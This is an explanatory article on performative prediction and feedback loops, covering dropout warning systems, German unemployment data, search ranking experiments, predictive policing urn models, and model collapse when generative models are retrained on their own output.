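Assignment to a higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%), so the system may have had no effect, or even a slightly harmful one. If these figures are percentage points, the standard error is about 3.6, and a study would need roughly four times as many pupils near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. Farina and Perdomo, citing the version of the study published in 2025, call the effect a "discontinuous jump". That wording is too strong for the 2023 estimate, which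 is compatible with no jump.

Even if the jump were real, successful help would make the high-risk predictions self-negating rather than self-fulfilling. Fewer of the students labeled high-risk would drop out, so the model would appear to have overestimated their risk in the new data. The system's accuracy more likely came from circumstances that it didn't affect. The researchers found that features of schools and districts were enough to target help about as well as individual scores, and that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

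It's also unclear what schools did with the predictions. About two thirds of districts logged on regularly. The department recommended, but didn't require, that they start with high-risk pupils. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. A small effect could therefore mean that the help didn't work or that few pupils got any.

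Randomized trials of other early warning systems had similar results. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report that the US Department of Education ran one in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, and assigned roughly half of the schools to adopt a system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. Results were similar in a two-year trial in 41 schools. The reduction in absence is evidence that introducing a warning system can change behaviour, but neither trial tested whether builders would keep the same model given the resulting data.

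### German unemployment records

The phrase "empirical echo chamber" comes from *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) and describes a theoretical worst case, not an observed effect. The paper analyses how well a model trained on a sample will perform on the whole population if both react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while everyone else does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a navigation app's forecasts during a trial, and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area might defy them after its release. The model's loss would be low during the trial and high afterwards.

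The paper proves upper limits on how much higher the loss can be outside the sample, and illustrates them with administrative records from the German Federal Employment Agency, a 2% sample of labour market records from 1975 to 2017 with over 60 million rows. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with 28 features to predict whether job seekers would stay unemployed. A job centre could use such predictions to decide who gets training, and effective training would make a prediction of long unemployment less likely to come true.

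In one cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. From this, Rodemann and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the model's logarithmic loss in the population exceeds its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this limit, and the changes in people's records for the other 0.29. The limit is loose, since predicting 50% for everybody gives a loss of only 0.69.

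A second exercise simulates giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers in a cohort of 41,585 people, starting with those at highest predicted risk and assuming that everyone trained finds a job. The upper limit on the difference in loss grew as more people received training. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The higher limit means that the theory guarantees less, but the actual error may not rise.

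The researchers stress that the exercise is an illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable. Without those records, nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 changes were caused by predictions. The study therefore uses data from real people but doesn't measure a performative effect or find a stable point.

### Moving search results

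The clearest measurement of influence comes from web search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 queries from more than 80 participants in their everyday use of Google and Bing. Because the arrangements were assigned at random, differences in clicks between them measure the causal effect of arrangement.

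| Change to the Google results page | Fall in clicks on the result that was originally first |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | 42% |
| Swap the first and third results | More than 50% |
| Move the first result down and add advertisements or shopping boxes | 66% |

The last figure is an average over searches for which Google normally shows such elements. The effect of position was even larger on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because participants used Bing less.

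The experiment grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service, partly by demoting its rivals in the search results. The researchers wanted to estimate the platform's "performative power", defined as the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by choosing a different action from a given set. The effect of any single action in the set is a lower bound on this maximum, so the platform's power over clicks is at least as large as the effect of swapping two results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this argument assumes that what one user sees does not affect another's clicks.

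Such an effect could make a poor ranking stable. Suppose a search engine puts the result with more clicks first, and moving any result from first place to second reduces its clicks by 42%. If the first result gets 100 clicks, the second will replace it only if it gets more than 100 from second place. To do so, it would have to be good enough to get more than 100/0.58, or about 172, clicks in first place. When two results differ by less than this ratio, the engine will keep whichever it happened to put first, and its click data will appear to justify either order.

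Real search engines may not behave this way, because click data can be corrected for position, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite a large literature on doing so. Their experiment didn't retrain Google's or Bing's ranking, so it showed that the arrangement changes clicks but not that the changed clicks keep the arrangement in place.

### Patrols that find what they look for

Predictive policing was one of the first applications in which researchers analysed this kind of loop. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled how a police force chooses where to patrol as draws from an urn. The urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for area A and another for area B. Each day, the force draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area it represents. If the patrol finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

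Suppose patrols are equally likely to find a crime in either area, but the initial records contain six crimes in A and four in B. If 60% of patrols then go to A, so will 60% of the crimes they find, and the data will appear to confirm the allocation, as they would for any other split. The long-run share of patrols in A is random, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so the initial imbalance does not reliably disappear.

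Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. Suppose patrols find a crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. A should get 12/22 of the patrols, or about 55%, in proportion to these rates. But A's share of the balls tends towards 100%, because A gains balls both from its higher crime rate and from the extra patrols that its earlier balls brought.

Ensign and colleagues proposed drawing a second ball whenever a patrol finds a crime, and recording the crime only if that ball has the other area's colour. This correction discounts crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, where more patrols would find more crimes anyway. If p is A's share of the balls, the daily chance of adding a ball for A is p × 0.12 × (1 − p), and for B it is (1 − p) × 0.10 × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so A gains 12 balls for every 10 that B gains, and its share approaches 55%.

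"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models a police force that sends more patrols where it has recorded more crime, and then records more crime there because the patrols are present. In the model, crimes reported by residents weaken this loop but don't remove it. The paper also simulates the loop with PredPol, a commercial prediction system. These results explain how patrol data could mislead a police force, but they depend on assumptions about how patrols find crimes and how the force updates its records. They don't show that any real force had settled on a patrol allocation that its own data kept confirming.

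### Designs that can detect the influence

Builders can measure the effect of their predictions by withholding them from a randomly chosen group. If the hospital in the cancer example kept treating everyone in such a holdout group, it would find that 40% of the group's patients with fast-growing tumours survived, compared with 20% of those outside it. The hospital could not detect this difference from its model's AUC and calibration after retraining.

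Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. Such a trial gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomizing caregivers instead of patients means that a doctor treating one patient doesn't have to ignore what she has learned from the predictions for another. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more patients. Detecting the fall in overall survival from 50% to 40% with 80% probability would take about 385 patients in each arm if their outcomes were independent. With 20 patients per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, it would take about 750 in each arm.

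Such trials are expensive. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Trials can also be unethical, and their results may not carry over to hospitals with different patients.

Cutoffs allow an easier comparison, but only for people close to them. In the ECMO example, a hospital could compare patients just below and just above the cutoff, with predictions of 9% and 11%. But once retraining had lowered the prediction for transplant patients to 0%, none of them would be near the cutoff, and the hospital could no longer use the comparison to learn how ECMO would affect them.

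Hospitals or schools can also adopt a model in a staggered rollout, at different times and ideally in random order. Those still waiting show what would have happened without it. This is more reliable than comparing one hospital before and after deployment, since other policies and general trends may also have changed. But the comparison ends when the last site adopts the model, so it can miss effects that build up slowly. In Wisconsin, schools took up the warning system quickly after its launch in 2012, which left few late adopters to compare with early ones.

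All three designs can give misleading results if people in one group affect those in another, as the two countries did in Fudenberg and Levine's example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that an investigator has to apply a platform's action to all users at once to show that the platform's power is large. For a navigation app, that could mean randomizing whole cities instead of individual drivers.

These designs measure how predictions influence outcomes, so testing stability also requires refitting the model. If refitting returns the same model but outcomes differ in the holdout group, the model is stable on data that its own predictions have changed.

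## Generative models trained on their own output

Builders rarely know how much of their data their own predictions have caused, but a generative model that learns only from its own output produces all of its training data. The model assigns a probability to every possible item, such as a text or an image, and generates new items by sampling from those probabilities. Builders usually train it with the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the item that occurred.

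Let p_θ be the distribution of the model's output. If that output is the only training data, then D(θ) = p_θ, and the risk of any other model θ′ on these data is

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ, p_θ′).

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is and does not depend on θ′. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best fit to the output of any model θ is therefore θ itself, so every model is stable. With unlimited data, as Hardt puts it, the model "does not move". A model that writes good prose and a model that writes gibberish are both stable, and neither one's output provides evidence against it.

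Performative risk is also a poor guide. Setting θ′ = θ removes the divergence and leaves PR(θ) = H(p_θ), so the optimal model is the one with the most predictable output. If a model writes "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, its performative risk is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9, and 0, the lowest possible value, at p = 1, where it always writes "yes". For this reason, researchers who study these loops usually measure a model's error on real data instead.

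### Mixing in real data

Suppose the builders describe some numbers by a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, and refit only its mean θ. In each round, a share λ of the data comes from the current model and the remaining 1 − λ from a real source with mean m. With unlimited data, the new estimate is the average of both:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)m + λθₜ.

Each round multiplies the estimate's distance from m by λ, which corresponds to the feedback strength b in the earlier linear examples. If λ is below 1, m is the only fixed point. With λ = 0.9 and a starting distance of 10, the distance is about 3.5 after 10 rounds and 0.05 after 50. With λ = 1, the estimate stays at its starting value.

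*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that real data have a similar role in much more general classes of models. The model that best fits the real data also best fits its own output, so it best fits any mixture of the two. It is therefore stable for every λ, even if no model in the class matches the real data exactly.

If the builders also fit the variance, the performative optimum differs from the stable model. When the real variance is σ², the stable model has variance σ², but the model with the lowest performative risk has variance (1 − λ)σ². At λ = 0.9, that is a tenth of the real variance. The narrower model has lower risk because its output is easier to predict and makes up most of the data. The stable model is clearly better for imitating the real data.

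Hardt derives the same recursion for the probabilities a language model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word). He assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every context separately. If λₜ is the generated share of the data in round t, then after t rounds the starting model's error has been multiplied by λ₀ × λ₁ × … × λₜ₋₁. The starting model's influence disappears only if this product tends to zero, which happens if some round uses only real data or if the shares of real data add up to infinity.

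The share of real data can thus shrink, but not too fast. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), so the initial error tends to zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product tends to 1/2, so half of the initial error remains even though every round includes some real data.

### Model collapse

With finite samples, a model trained only on its own output changes from round to round, because each fit contains some sampling error. The next round trains on data from this slightly wrong model. Since every model is stable, retraining doesn't tend to correct the error.

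In the Gaussian example, suppose the builders fit both the mean and the variance to 100 generated numbers in each round. The mean wanders, and the variance tends to shrink even though the usual estimate of it is right on average. This happens because the errors multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10%, for example, leaves the variance 1% lower than before. With 100 numbers per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time, to 36% of its original value after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. Bertrand and colleagues note that larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 numbers per round, the typical variance would take about 100 rounds to fall by 1%.

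Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of degeneration "model collapse". They prove that the variance of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian goes to zero with probability 1. They also consider a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000 phrases, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. Rare phrases tend to disappear first, and eventually only one phrase is left. These proofs assume that each generation learns only from the one before it. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint of this condition in the original article.

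Their experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on real Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on test text from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token, so lower is better.) The model then generated continuations of the training passages, which they used to train the next model, and so on. Later models did worse on the real test text, but the decline was small when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. Later models also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

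### Keeping the old data

These proofs assume that builders discard all earlier data each time they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new generated text on the internet is added to the old human text instead of replacing it. They compare replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where each model generates noisy outcomes for the next one to fit. The table gives the expected error on real data as a multiple of the first model's error. Its middle column covers a variant in which the builders discard the real data but generate a larger dataset each time.

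| Model | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger generated sets | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When the builders replace the data, every round adds as much error as the first. When they keep everything, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. In the middle column, each round adds 1/i, so the total grows without limit, though slowly. Having more data therefore explains part of the benefit, but keeping the original data also matters.

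Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss on test stories, while keeping all of it left the loss the same or lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment. Keeping the data also prevented deterioration in a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It helped less with an image model trained on photographs of faces. That model's error still rose slowly, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

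Whether accumulating generated data "avoids collapse" depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the phrase to mean that the error stays bounded, but their bound allows 64% more error than the first model had. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating generated data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

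Old data can also slow the correction of an initial error. Hardt analyses a pool that keeps everything and receives fixed amounts of real and generated data in each round. If a tenth of each addition is real, the initial error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Training only on the latest model's output, mixed with the same 10% of fresh real data, would cut it to a tenth in 22 rounds. The error falls slowly in the pool because everything the early models generated is still there. If the pool starts with good human text, there is little initial error to correct, and the old data are an advantage.

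### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues give a condition under which retraining converges to the model that fits the real data best. If the builders use k generated examples for every real one, it is enough that

k(1 + c) < 1/2,

where c is zero if the class can match the real data exactly and grows as the best fit gets worse. Even with a perfect class, this means fewer than one generated example for every two real ones, or a generated share below a third. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a starting model close to the best one.

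This condition is sufficient but probably much stricter than necessary. In the Gaussian example, if a third of the training data is generated, each round reduces the error to a third of its previous size, and any generated share below 100% eventually removes it. In the image experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images, remained stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On 70,000 photographs of faces, the same kind of model was stable only when k was below about 0.5. Every model trained only on its own output deteriorated.

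More recent papers seem to disagree about how much real data builders need. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the standard remedy is to keep using human data in training. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human data can prevent collapse, but says small, fixed proportions are insufficient and asks how much is needed. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. Hardt, however, finds that any fixed proportion of real data is enough.

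Sampling error explains at least some of this disagreement, since Hardt's result leaves it out. If the builders draw a fresh sample each round, the Gaussian mean's typical error settles at 1/√(1 − λ²) times the error from a single round. That factor is 1.15 when half the data are generated, 2.3 at 90%, and 7.1 at 99%. Keeping 1% of the data real is therefore enough to stop the error from growing forever, but the model may still be much worse than one trained on real data. Whether 1% prevents collapse depends on whether collapse means unbounded error or any serious loss of quality.

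Builders who collect text from the web also may not know their λ. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output to avoid training it on its own translations. But most text carries no such mark. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that earlier studies describe collapse but offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains too much generated text.

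### Publishing the likeliest answer

So far, the model has published random samples from its own probabilities. If it publishes its most likely answer instead, the distribution map changes, and most models are no longer stable, even with unlimited data. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of women in healthcare who could be either nurses or doctors. Human labelers chose "nurse" two thirds of the time. A model that samples labels from its probabilities will also label two thirds of the women nurses, which leaves the proportions unchanged, but if it always gives the most likely label, it will label all of them nurses.

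If 80% of the labels come from the second kind of model and 20% from people, only 6.7% of all the labels are "doctor". Refitting gives a 93.3% chance of "nurse", so the model keeps labeling everyone a nurse and is stable. A model that started by labeling everyone a doctor would also be stable, because 86.7% of the labels would then be "doctor". Like the bank with two correct predictions, these builders could end up at either stable point, though labeling everyone a doctor contradicts most of the human labels.

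Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose that, whatever labels the training data contain, the model's own labels are at most δ more biased than those data. If the data settle at an excess bias of B, the model's labels have a bias of at most B + δ. They make up a share λ of the new data, so B can be at most λ(B + δ), and the model's own bias is at most

B + δ = δ/(1 − λ).

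With 80% generated labels, the bias can thus reach five times δ, and with 50% it can reach twice δ.

They tested this in three settings, with training sets that grew in every round:

- **Pictures of dogs.** Half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points with 80% generated labels and by 0.3 points with 50%. Its overall accuracy improved, because it had more data.
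- **Photographs of activities.** In activities where about 70% of the human labels said "female", the first model already said so 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% with 80% generated labels and 95% with 50%. Here δ was about 20 points, so the theoretical limit exceeded 100% and ruled nothing out.
- **Text.** The researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences, with 80% of the new data generated. When it sampled from its likelier words, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

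The bias does not always grow in a harmful direction. With beam search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes amplification of social bias in language models that learn from generated biographies.

Taori and Hashimoto also made beam search more stable by training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorized its data and its outputs behaved more like random draws. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks was 0.8 instead of 5.7. But the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so the longer training is a poor remedy, though it is a useful test of their explanation.

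These results complicate the evidence for model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text by beam search, so that choice, rather than retraining itself, may have caused some of the decline they saw. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random and still found a decline when they replaced the data. The decline was faster at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier.

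### People between the model and the data

A generative model generates its share of the data directly, so its builders can inspect that share before release. All the experiments in this section ran the loop on the researchers' own computers. Such an experiment could not show how borrowers would react to a new interest rate, and a bank's data depend on that reaction.

This advantage is smaller when people choose which outputs to publish. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of rhyming and non-rhyming poems, and its users publish the rhyming ones twice as often. Rhyming poems then make up 67% of the published ones. If each new model learns only from the poems published in the previous round, that share rises to 80%, then 89%, and reaches 99.9% after ten rounds. Any share would be stable without selection, but here only 0% and 100% are, and even a few rhyming poems are enough to move the share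 away from 0%. If half of the training data are human poems, half of which rhyme, the model keeps writing both kinds, but the rhyming share of its poems settles at 64% instead of returning to 50%, as it would without selection.

The same arithmetic can improve a model. If users publish correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, the share of correct answers grows just as the share of rhyming poems did. *SynthSentry* lists curation among the factors that determine what persists when models are repeatedly trained on their own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that users' tastes may change too, and cites work on both performative prediction and model collapse.

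Editing a model's output adds information the model did not have. A translator who corrects a machine translation, for example, supplies some real data even if most of the words stay the same. Counting the whole text as generated would therefore overstate λ, and counting it all as human would understate it.

People may also change how they write after reading generated text, so the real source in Hardt's formula, which he assumes is fixed, may shift. In the Gaussian example, suppose the human average lies a fraction c of the way from m to the model's mean. Each round then multiplies the error by λ + (1 − λ)c instead of λ. If half the data are generated and c = 0.5, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so retraining still converges to m, but more slowly. If people copied the model completely (c = 1), the factor would be 1, and every value of the mean would again be stable, even though people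 wrote half of the data.
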